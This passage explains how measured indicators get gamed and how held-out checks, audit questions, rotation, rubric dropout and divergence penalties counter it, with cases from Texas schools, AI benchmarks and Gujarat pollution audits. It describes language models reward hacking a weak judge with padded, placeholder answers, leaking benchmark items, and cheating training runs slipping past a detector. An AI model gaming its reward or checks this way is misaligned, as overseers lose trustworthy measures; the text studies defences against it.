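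The comparison can take years to reveal cosmetic action. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between the two indicators' changes combines four such errors, so its standard deviation is 4 points. If cosmetic action adds 3 points a year to the scored reading, the gap after one year is well within the range of chance. After three years it is 9 points, just large enough to distinguish from chance.

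The two indicators also need different sources of error, which the reward for legal answers and its diagnostic lacked. As with any independent reading, the optimizer must be unable to influence the held-out indicator or gain from it. It also must not learn the indicator's details. Someone must be willing to act on a gap between the two indicators, and a person who takes credit for the scored indicator's rise is unlikely to do so.

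### Two tests in Texas

Pupils' knowledge is a stock that teaching builds up over years and that later learning depends on. In the 1990s, Texas measured it with a state test of reading and mathematics. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's were very similar.

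*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores on the Texas state test with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. NAEP produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so nobody can reward a school for its result. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, which lets the assessment cover more of the subject.

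Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations, which can be compared across tests. For scale, small classes raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about the same as in the rest of the country. So only about a third of the improvement on the state test appeared on NAEP.

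Some of the progress was real. NAEP scores in fourth-grade mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, much faster than they did nationally, although scores on the state test rose even faster.

The tests also showed different gaps between white and black students. On NAEP, white fourth graders averaged one standard deviation above black fourth graders in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half that size and had shrunk considerably. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority pupils might be spending more time on narrow test preparation.

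Low motivation on NAEP can't easily explain the difference in gains between NAEP and the state test. Pupils may try less hard on a test that has no consequences for them, but if their effort is equally low every year, the change in scores over time is unaffected. Some pupils were also close to the maximum score on the state test, which could have narrowed the racial gap artificially but would have made the state's gains look smaller.

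Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. State test results were a poor guide to which of these schools did well on the other tests, with correlations of −0.07 to 0.21. The schools were not a representative sample, and with only 20 of them, a true correlation of 0.4 could produce a figure near zero by chance.

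The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas governor George W. Bush was a candidate. An opinion article in The New York Times, *The Real Improvement in Texas Schools* (2000), called the paper flawed and misleading. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes its apparent conflict with the work of another RAND team, which had praised the state's NAEP results. The two findings are compatible, because Texas pupils could do well on NAEP compared with pupils from similar backgrounds even if much of the rise on the state's own test was inflated.

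### Do the tests measure different things?

Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, so one could object that Texas may have taught its own curriculum well while NAEP tested something else. In 2001 a panel convened by NAEP's governing board took a similar view. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, since differences in format and difficulty could make the trends diverge.

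Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, answer that the panel confused the test with what people use it to find out. They define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than pupils' gains in mastery of the subject warrant. It has two main causes besides cheating.

In reallocation, teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones. Suppose mathematics has ten equally important topics and the state test always covers the same six. Pupils gain 10 points on each of those six and lose 5 on each of the others. Scores on the state test rise by 10 points, but a test of all ten topics would show that knowledge of mathematics rose by only 4. The second test is useful because it includes the four topics that the state test omits.

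The other is coaching, which exploits unimportant details of the test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorizes them can get the answer without understanding the theorem.

Koretz and Béguin's reply is more convincing about question format than about content, because hardly anyone wants to know how well pupils answer one style of question. But a state may reasonably decide that some of NAEP's topics aren't worth teaching, and then NAEP would understate its progress. The state has to say what its scores are supposed to measure before anyone compares the tests.

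### Audit questions inside the scored test

A separate audit test is often unavailable. NAEP tests only three grades, and not every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit questions into the scored test. Some of these questions would cover neglected topics, and others would present familiar topics in an unfamiliar way, such as a Pythagorean problem whose answer isn't a whole number. If pupils improve much more on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, the scores are probably inflated.

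If the designers include audit questions from the first year, they get a clean baseline, but they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have time to study the audit questions too. The designers could slow that learning by preparing several sets of audit questions at the start and alternating them.

If the designers wait a few years to add audit questions, they can target known tricks, but they won't have a baseline from before the coaching began. Testing agencies usually repeat some questions from year to year to keep scores on the same scale. When pupils do better on the repeated questions, the agency concludes that they know more. If teachers have coached pupils on those questions, the inflation becomes part of the scale, and audit questions added later can't show how much had already occurred. They can still show which schools have unusually large gaps between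 scores on the audit questions and the others.

In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tested the idea by checking whether audit questions could detect score inflation in New York, where it was already well known. Over the first three years of the state's eighth-grade mathematics test, the average score had risen nearly seven times as much as NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period.

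In one pilot, the researchers added six audit questions to a separate trial test. In another, they placed up to four in each version of the real test. In the third, they used new questions that the state had written on parts of its curriculum it had not tested before. They expected a larger gap among pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" level the year before, because schools gain most by raising those pupils to that level. They also expected a larger gap in poorer schools, where earlier studies had found more test preparation.

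Many of the trials showed these patterns, but several found nothing. Each of those had little statistical power, so they don't refute the idea, though they suggest that a handful of audit questions can miss even severe inflation.

### How a held-out indicator wears out

People who use a held-out indicator to make decisions gradually adapt those decisions to its errors, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a forest agency compares 100 equally good management policies. It measures each with a held-out reading whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, then adopts the policy with the highest reading. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen policy looks about 5 points better than it is.

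| Equally good policies compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

Choosing the winner does no harm here, and it helps if the policies really differ. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the same as the measurement error, the winner measures about 7 points above average but is really about 3.5 points above. The agency goes wrong only if it treats the reading as the winner's true quality. Measuring again corrects this if the errors are different each time, but if they come from fixed quirks, such as the particular questions in a test, the new reading will be inflated too.

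The damage is worse when each reading guides the next attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with machine-learning competitions, in which teams predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team can submit random guesses, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52%, but the vote would score about 57%. On new data, both would be right half the time.

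A held-out indicator can eventually agree with the scored one even though both are wrong. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to the label they were supposed to predict. They split the data into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each. A simulated analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was above 63% on both sets, so comparing them would not have revealed that its true accuracy was 50%.

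### Revealing less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm, and only for averages such as a model's accuracy.

The algorithm calculates the average on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

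An analyst can therefore ask many questions, as long as the training set is rarely misleading. The number of questions allowed can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set if the number of large disagreements between the two sets grows more slowly than the square of the holdout set's size. In the experiment with random variables, Thresholdout prevented the false result and reported accuracy to within about 4 percentage points.

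The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than that experiment used. According to the formula in the proof, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, requires about 1.7 million holdout records. A fishery survey with a few hundred hauls falls far short of that. The proof also assumes that the records are independent samples from an unchanging population, but a fish stock changes. The guarantee protects only against learning the chance errors in a sample. If a forest map counts plantations as native forest, Thresholdout's answers will contain the same error.

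Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits competitions. It shows a team a new score only if the score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can make the worst-case error ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the method does no harm but not how much it helps. A team can get around some of the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

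### Private test sets for AI models

AI developers use private test sets similarly, but reported scores leak information about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), developers had reported about 10,000 scores by 2024 on the same 100 private tasks of ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 systems each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69% by luck. This shows that 100 tasks give little protection against that many attempts, though it doesn't estimate ARC's actual inflation, because real systems resemble each other and differ in quality.

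The test questions can also leak. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. The evaluator then has to trust the developer not to train on them. The FACTS Grounding benchmark publishes half of its test set and keeps the other half private. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. This check works only if the private half hasn't leaked.

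*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have not yet had their final training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. The study covered 20 benchmarks. When the leaked examples earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the models' ranking changed.

None of this shows how fast private test sets lose value. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning their scores could no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test set private made little difference. But only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show whether privacy helps. A benchmark can also saturate because models have mastered the task, so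 saturation doesn't show that a private set has leaked.

### Stopping, investigating and rewarding

A held-out indicator protects against degradation only if people act on its readings. But those actions affect what happens to the optimizer, so the indicator starts to become a scored one. Some actions reduce this problem because they reveal much less to the optimizer about the indicator than others do.

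Dwork and colleagues provide a way to compare them. If an optimizer could have seen any of *N* different histories of results, the chance that its next choice benefits from a misleading error is at most *N* times the chance without feedback. Suppose the chance without feedback is one in a million and the designer runs 100 checks.

| Use of the held-out indicator | Possible histories | Chance of a misleading result |
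|---|---|---|
| Stop for good at the first alarm | 101 | at most 1 in 9,900 |
| Investigate each alarm, up to three | 166,751 | at most 1 in 6 |
| Pay for every reading on a 100-point scale | 100¹⁰⁰ | no useful limit |

These are upper limits, and an optimizer may not exploit everything it could learn. But they show why rewarding it for every reading is so different from stopping it when an alarm goes off.

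Stopping a run when a held-out indicator raises an alarm reveals little about the indicator only if the developer doesn't then restart. Suppose every training run of a model learns to cheat, and the indicator misses one cheating run in ten. A developer who restarts after each alarm will need ten attempts on average to get a run that passes, and that run will still be cheating. The restarts will have selected for cheating that the indicator can't detect. After repeated alarms, the developer should therefore change the reward or the training data before trying again.

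An investigation can also reveal more than the table suggests. If inspectors tell a school that its pupils failed the Pythagorean question with a decimal answer, teachers can prepare the next class for it. The inspectors would reveal less if they observed lessons or tested pupils on other material, and reported only those findings.

Rewarding an optimizer for a held-out indicator gives it a reason to raise that indicator and regular feedback on what works. If Texas had paid teachers for NAEP gains, teachers would have had a reason to coach for NAEP too, and the state would have needed a third test to check NAEP. In New York, after NAEP results diverged from the state's, officials publicly called the state scores misleading and promised to make the state tests less predictable. This changed the scored test without rewarding any school for its NAEP results.

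Koretz and Béguin hope that audit questions will also discourage narrow test preparation. For that to happen, teachers must know that the questions exist and expect consequences. Teachers then have a reason to want good audit results, but this does little harm as long as they can't predict the questions, because the surest way to prepare pupils is then to teach the whole subject. A bigger obstacle may be finding someone to run the audit. Koretz and Béguin note that everyone in the American system had an incentive to maximize score gains, and an audit can only leave those gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that either the policy must change or an independent body with no stake in the gains must get involved.

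## Rotating and randomizing the indicators that are scored

A held-out indicator doesn't affect the optimizer's score, so it gives the optimizer no reason to maintain the stock. To reward upkeep, a designer can build a pool of indicators, score only a few at a time, and change which ones are scored, either on a schedule or at random. An optimizer that can't tell which indicators will be scored has to prepare for all of them or risk a low score on those it neglects.

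### Three indicators out of ten

Suppose a software company has ten indicators of its codebase's health and scores three of them each quarter. The team earns 100 for each scored indicator that passes. It can make any one indicator pass with a cosmetic action that costs 40, or make all ten pass with a real repair that costs 200.

If the company names the three scored indicators in advance, the team can spend 120 to game them and collect 300, for a net gain of 180. Repair also brings in 300 but nets only 100. If the company instead draws the three at random after the team has finished, each indicator has a 30% chance of counting, so gaming one brings in 30 on average and costs 40. Repair still nets 100, because whichever three are drawn will pass.

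| What the team does | Company names three in advance | Company draws three afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Games three indicators | 180 | −30 |
| Games all ten separately | −100 | −100 |
| Repairs the code | 100 | 100 |
| Uses one trick, costing 120, that passes all ten | 180 | 180 |

If the three scored indicators are announced in advance, a team can game them for 120 instead of making repairs. With a random draw, the team has to game all ten to be sure of its 300, which costs 400. The draw loses its effect if one trick works on every indicator, such as altering the tool that produces the readings, or if separate tricks are cheap enough. At 15 each, gaming all ten would net 150.

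The team must also be unable to predict the draw or act after it. If the rotation follows a known schedule, the team knows in advance which indicators will be scored, just as the EPA's published monitoring calendar revealed which days would be monitored.

Paying 30 for a pass on each of the ten indicators would give the same average rewards without a random draw. If measuring is cheap and the team cares only about its average pay, the company has no reason to randomize. When readings are expensive, a draw saves money because the company takes three readings instead of ten.

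### When an announcement works better

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that people preparing for civil service examinations would study everything if they couldn't know what the examiners would ask, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. But secrecy also spreads the incentive over everything that might be tested, which makes it too weak to motivate some people.

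Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares secret and announced monitoring using the example of speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch two of a road's ten stretches, and the fine is 100. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding on any stretch costs 20 on average. A driver who gains 10 from speeding on a stretch obeys the limit on all ten, while one who gains 50 speeds on all ten. If the police announce their positions, both drivers slow down on the two watched stretches and speed on the other eight. Secrecy therefore stops the first driver from speeding on eight more stretches than an announcement would, but an announcement stops the second driver on two more than secrecy would.

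Lazear applies this to school tests. Pupils who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, so the school should announce exactly what the test will cover, whereas pupils who learn easily will study more if the requirements are vague. By the same reasoning, random inspection suits a forest owner who can maintain the whole forest cheaply. An owner whose upkeep is very expensive might ignore a small chance of inspection but still protect a few plots that the inspectors had named.

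A larger fine can replace the announcement. With a fine of 300, speeding on an unknown stretch costs 60 on average, so both drivers obey everywhere. This works only if the public and the courts will accept a fine that large for a single offense.

### Uncertain weights

In Lazear's account, the designer can test only some of what matters. Ederer and colleagues show that keeping people uncertain can help even a designer who can measure everything.

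Suppose a company wants its software teams to improve both tests and documentation. Each team finds one of these easier, and only the team knows which. If the company pays the same for both, each team does only the easier work. The company could pay extra for the harder work if it knew which that was. Letting teams choose between two pay schemes doesn't help, because each team will pick the one that pays extra for the work it finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay rises in a straight line with each measure, no set of openly stated schemes to choose from gets both kinds of team to do both tasks.

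Their alternative is to toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate, without letting the team know the result until it has done the work. A team that neglects one task could then lose a lot of pay, so a team that dislikes risk does some of each. In the simplest version, only the task that the coin selects earns anything. The easier task then gets more effort than the harder one by

ln(*h*)/(*rb*),

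where *h* is how many times as costly the harder task is, *r* is the team's aversion to risk and *b* is the rate of pay. If *h* is 1.5 and *b* is 1, their equations give these results:

| Risk aversion *r* | Share of effort on the harder task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 42% |

A team that is not very averse to risk treats the coin toss as if it were scored on the average of the two tasks, and still does only the easier one. A more cautious team balances its work between the tasks but demands higher pay for taking the risk.

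An open scheme is therefore better if the company knows which task each team finds harder, if teams find both equally hard, or if they aren't risk-averse enough to hedge. It is also better if the company cares less about balance than teams care about avoiding the harder task. Uncertainty is most likely to be worth its drawbacks when teams only slightly prefer one task, are strongly averse to risk, and the errors in the two measures are small or tend to occur together.

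Ederer and colleagues found that teams balance their work even more if the company picks the scheme after seeing the results than if it commits to a coin toss. Teams expect it to choose the cheaper scheme, which pays most for whatever they neglected.

These conclusions assume a limit on how complex the company's contracts can be. Without that limit, some open contract would match the coin toss at lower cost, although it might be too complicated for anyone to understand. The model also assumes that gaming means concentrating on the easier of two useful tasks. It has no cosmetic actions, so it applies best to an optimizer that maintains one part of a stock and neglects the rest.

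There is little evidence from practice on whether rotating or randomizing indicators reduces gaming. Ederer and colleagues give two examples, but neither shows whether gaming fell. The first is a 2004 proposal by Bevan and Hood to assess English hospitals more randomly. The second involves American law schools that took fewer full-time students to raise their median admission scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. U.S. News, the magazine that ranks the schools, responded that it would stop being completely open about its method.

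### The performance paradox

Organizations also change their measures without planning a rotation. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described this in 1994 as the performance paradox. They observed that organizations keep adding performance measures that correlate only weakly with the old ones. They argued that organizations keep control partly by not knowing exactly what performance is.

Measures need replacing because they stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones, which Meyer calls running down. In *The running down of performance measures* (2003), he argues that people generally improve whatever their organization measures, whether or not the performance it wants also improves. Either way, the differences between their scores usually shrink. The classic case is the batting average in American baseball, where the gap between the best and worst major-league players has narrowed, according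 to Business Standard. Meyer's book, *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), also gives the examples of the length of hospital stays and the number of emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants.

ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, lists four causes. People may really improve, or they may learn to manipulate the measure. An organization may replace its poor performers, leaving only good ones to compare. The fourth is suppression, in which differences remain but people hide or disregard them.

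As in the heated house, real variation shrinks while measurement error stays the same. Suppose the error in power plants' readings has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the weaker plants catch up and the standard deviation of true differences falls from 10 points to 2.5, the share of the variance in readings that comes from true differences falls from 80% to 20%. A manager who kept giving bonuses to the plants with the highest readings would then mostly be rewarding luck.

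A new measure has to rank the plants differently from the old one, or it would already have become uninformative too. But a weak correlation between the two isn't enough to tell whether the new measure is useful, mostly noise, or measuring something else.

Replacing an indicator is particularly risky in a degradation monitor because it can remove the incentive to prevent degradation. If every plant has few emergency shutdowns because managers work hard to prevent them, the count no longer helps to rank the plants, but managers may still be careful because it is scored. Returning the count to a pool from which it might be drawn again, instead of abandoning it, keeps some of that incentive.

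### Dropping criteria during training

In the most direct experiment, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini, also the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, scored the answers against rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. Many criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was well organized. A model can learn to satisfy that criterion on every question by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content.

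Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on other questions with different rubrics. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked these answers. The stronger judge, whose mark is the gold score, cost about 20 times as much to run, so the researchers used it only for checking.

Without rotation, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score on the same test rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

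Rubric Dropout removes a random part of each rubric before calculating the reward, leaving at least three criteria. It scores all 16 of the model's answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The selection changes at every step, and tests use the full rubric. The table shows average gold scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size (parameters) and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
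|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the late gold score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping them hardly affected the training judge's score on the full training rubrics.

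Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the gold score of the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, 18.0 points with about 30% dropped and 16.4 with about 50% dropped. Stopping training before the decline would have helped more, because the run without dropout had reached 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run in the table. But a developer needs a held-out judge to know when to stop, while dropout requires no extra judging.

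The gain in medicine is also uncertain. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran every setting once except one: they trained the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine twice with about half the criteria dropped. Its late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than that of the run without dropout, and the 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than the bigger model's 2-point gain. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

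### Why dropout might work, and why only partly

A training algorithm isn't risk-averse, so the hedging that Ederer and colleagues describe can't explain the result. Dropout also doesn't change which answers earn the most on average. In the researchers' analysis, dropping a random fraction of the criteria shrinks every answer's expected lead by the same proportion, before the algorithm rescales the rewards.

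Randomly dropping criteria changes how reliable an answer's lead is. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because it meets a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by 4 points because it meets four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer keeps either its whole lead or none of it, while the second keeps between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about a trick that satisfies one criterion than about a broad improvement, and may learn the trick more slowly. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

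The model's answers partly fit that account. Without dropout, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. With dropout, the wording stayed more varied.

Much of the false credit remained, though. At step 600 in science, the training judge considered about 88% of the test criteria met for the largest model trained with half the criteria dropped, but the stronger judge considered only 53% met. This is probably because the same weak judge scores every criterion, so an answer that exploits the judge's general leniency gains on whichever criteria remain, just as the software team's single trick passes all ten indicators.

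Dropping more criteria did not always help. In medicine, the largest model did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. When the researchers gave extra weight to criteria that currently separated good answers from bad ones, the late gold score fell to 27.0%, below the 28.2% from ordinary training. They attribute this to added pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game. Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on manipulable data is consistent with this explanation.

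### Near-duplicates

Randomly dropping criteria works poorly when several of them reward the same content. In one medical rubric, three criteria concern the age after which an elbow injury becomes rare in children. If each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards that content.

Block Dropout, the researchers' second method, groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. The researchers report a higher late gold score than with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and field, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, depends on which runs they compared. They used the second run of each method, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout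 23.1. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

The software company has the same problem if its pool contains near-duplicates. Suppose one trick costing 40 passes five of the ten indicators. On average, 1.5 of those five are scored, so the trick nets 110, more than the 100 from repair. The company can fix this by treating the five as one kind of indicator, which leaves six kinds, then drawing three kinds at random and scoring one indicator from each. Gaming any one kind now nets 10 on average, and gaming all six nets 60, less than repair.

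Similar wording is only a rough guide to which indicators belong together. Two indicators can look unrelated and still be falsified by the same trick, for instance because they take their data from the same log. The company would do better to group indicators by what could falsify them.

### What rotation costs

Rotation makes pay partly a matter of luck. Suppose two software teams each pass seven of ten indicators, and the company draws three indicators at random for each team and pays 100 for each one passed. Each team has a 29% chance of earning the full 300 and an 18% chance of earning 100 or less. Using the same draw for both teams guarantees them equal pay only if they fail the same indicators. When a model is being trained, luck averages out over hundreds of steps, but an employee may have only a few appraisals before a promotion decision.

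Drawing indicators at random also interrupts the record. If the company reads only the three it draws, successive quarters share fewer than one indicator on average, and 29% of the time they share none. Meyer illustrates the value of continuity with the thermometer charities use to show how much they have raised. Reaching half the target by the middle of a campaign is reassuring if earlier campaigns with similar targets went the same way. If the target doubles, that experience may no longer help. The company can keep its record by reading all ten indicators and scoring three, but then it gives up the savings. The team also had a reason to game all ten before the draw, so the seven unscored indicators aren't held out, and an independent check has to come from outside the pool.

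A large pool is also hard to maintain, because someone has to look after ten indicators and check that each still tracks the stock. Indicators that don't respond to repair reduce the team's average gain from repairing the code. With one such indicator among the ten, the gain drops from 100 to 70. With three it is 10, and with four the team loses 20. A designer who adds weak indicators to make the pool less predictable may therefore end up with no upkeep.

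Finally, the optimizer can learn every indicator in the pool. Even if the company keeps the list secret and reveals only what it scored, after five draws the team will, on average, have seen all but one or two of the ten indicators. Suppose each trick costs 40 to develop and nothing to reuse, while the team has to repeat the repair every quarter. If the team develops all ten tricks in the first quarter, it loses 100 that quarter but is 500 ahead by the end of the third, compared with 300 if it had chosen repair.

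The company can replace indicators, but the team then only has to find a new trick for each new one. For repair to be as worthwhile as gaming in the long run, the company would have to replace five of the ten indicators every quarter. If each repair kept the code healthy for two quarters, replacing three every quarter would be enough.

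## Penalizing disagreement between indicators

A designer who uses several indicators to monitor one stock can compare them as well as rotate them. Real repair usually raises most of the readings, while a cosmetic action often raises only one. A divergence penalty lowers the score when the readings disagree, so an optimizer gains less by raising only one.

### Three readings and one trick

The usual formula is

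score = average reading − *k* × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the readings and *k* sets how heavily disagreement counts. A stricter variant ignores the average and uses the lowest reading as the score.

Suppose a software company has three indicators of its codebase's health, all starting at zero. A repair raises each by 1. A cosmetic action raises one by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. Both raise the average to 1, but the readings have a standard deviation of 0 after the repair and 1.41 after the cosmetic action. If the score is the average minus *k* times the standard deviation, with *k* = 0.5, the repair scores 1 and the cosmetic action scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

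| Action | Readings | Average | Average − 0.5 × spread | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trick that works on one indicator | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Trick that works on all three | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair that shows in only one indicator so far | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

The penalty reduces the gain from the trick of raising a single reading, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Raising one of three readings by *a* raises the score by *a*(1 − 1.41*k*)/3. At *k* = 0.5, the team would have to raise that reading by about 10 to gain as much as the repair does. If *k* is above 0.71, raising one reading alone lowers the score.

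Some designers subtract the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which penalizes large discrepancies much more than small ones. With a coefficient of 0.5, a team can gain at most 0.25 from one reading, by raising it 1.5 points. Raising it by 3 gains nothing, and raising it by 6 gives a score of −2, although no reading is below zero.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula to derive three of these rules: the plain average, the lowest reading, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the formula, an adversary shifts weight toward the lowest readings but is penalized for departing from equal weights. The score approaches the average as this penalty grows, and equals the lowest reading when there is no penalty. The variance rule is exact when the readings are normally distributed. Otherwise it can push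 the score below the lowest reading, which no choice of weights could produce.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from an experiment that penalized auditors when their readings differed from someone else's. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). A full set of measurements would usually cost more than that, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

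Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

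In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

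Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, but they didn't disappear. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

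Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such experiments, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

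The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator enforced the limits. It seldom threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities for a small violation, but usually did when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The estimated average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

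Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Those effects may also depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

Pay for accuracy started a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. When it did, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But everyone in the new system got it at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump.

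The experiment therefore supports a package that includes a divergence penalty, but provides less evidence about the penalty alone. The package made honest measurement the easiest way to agree with the second reading, because auditors didn't know which plants the colleges would visit. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began colluding with auditors. In China, contracts with the cities being monitored had compromised the companies running the air monitors.

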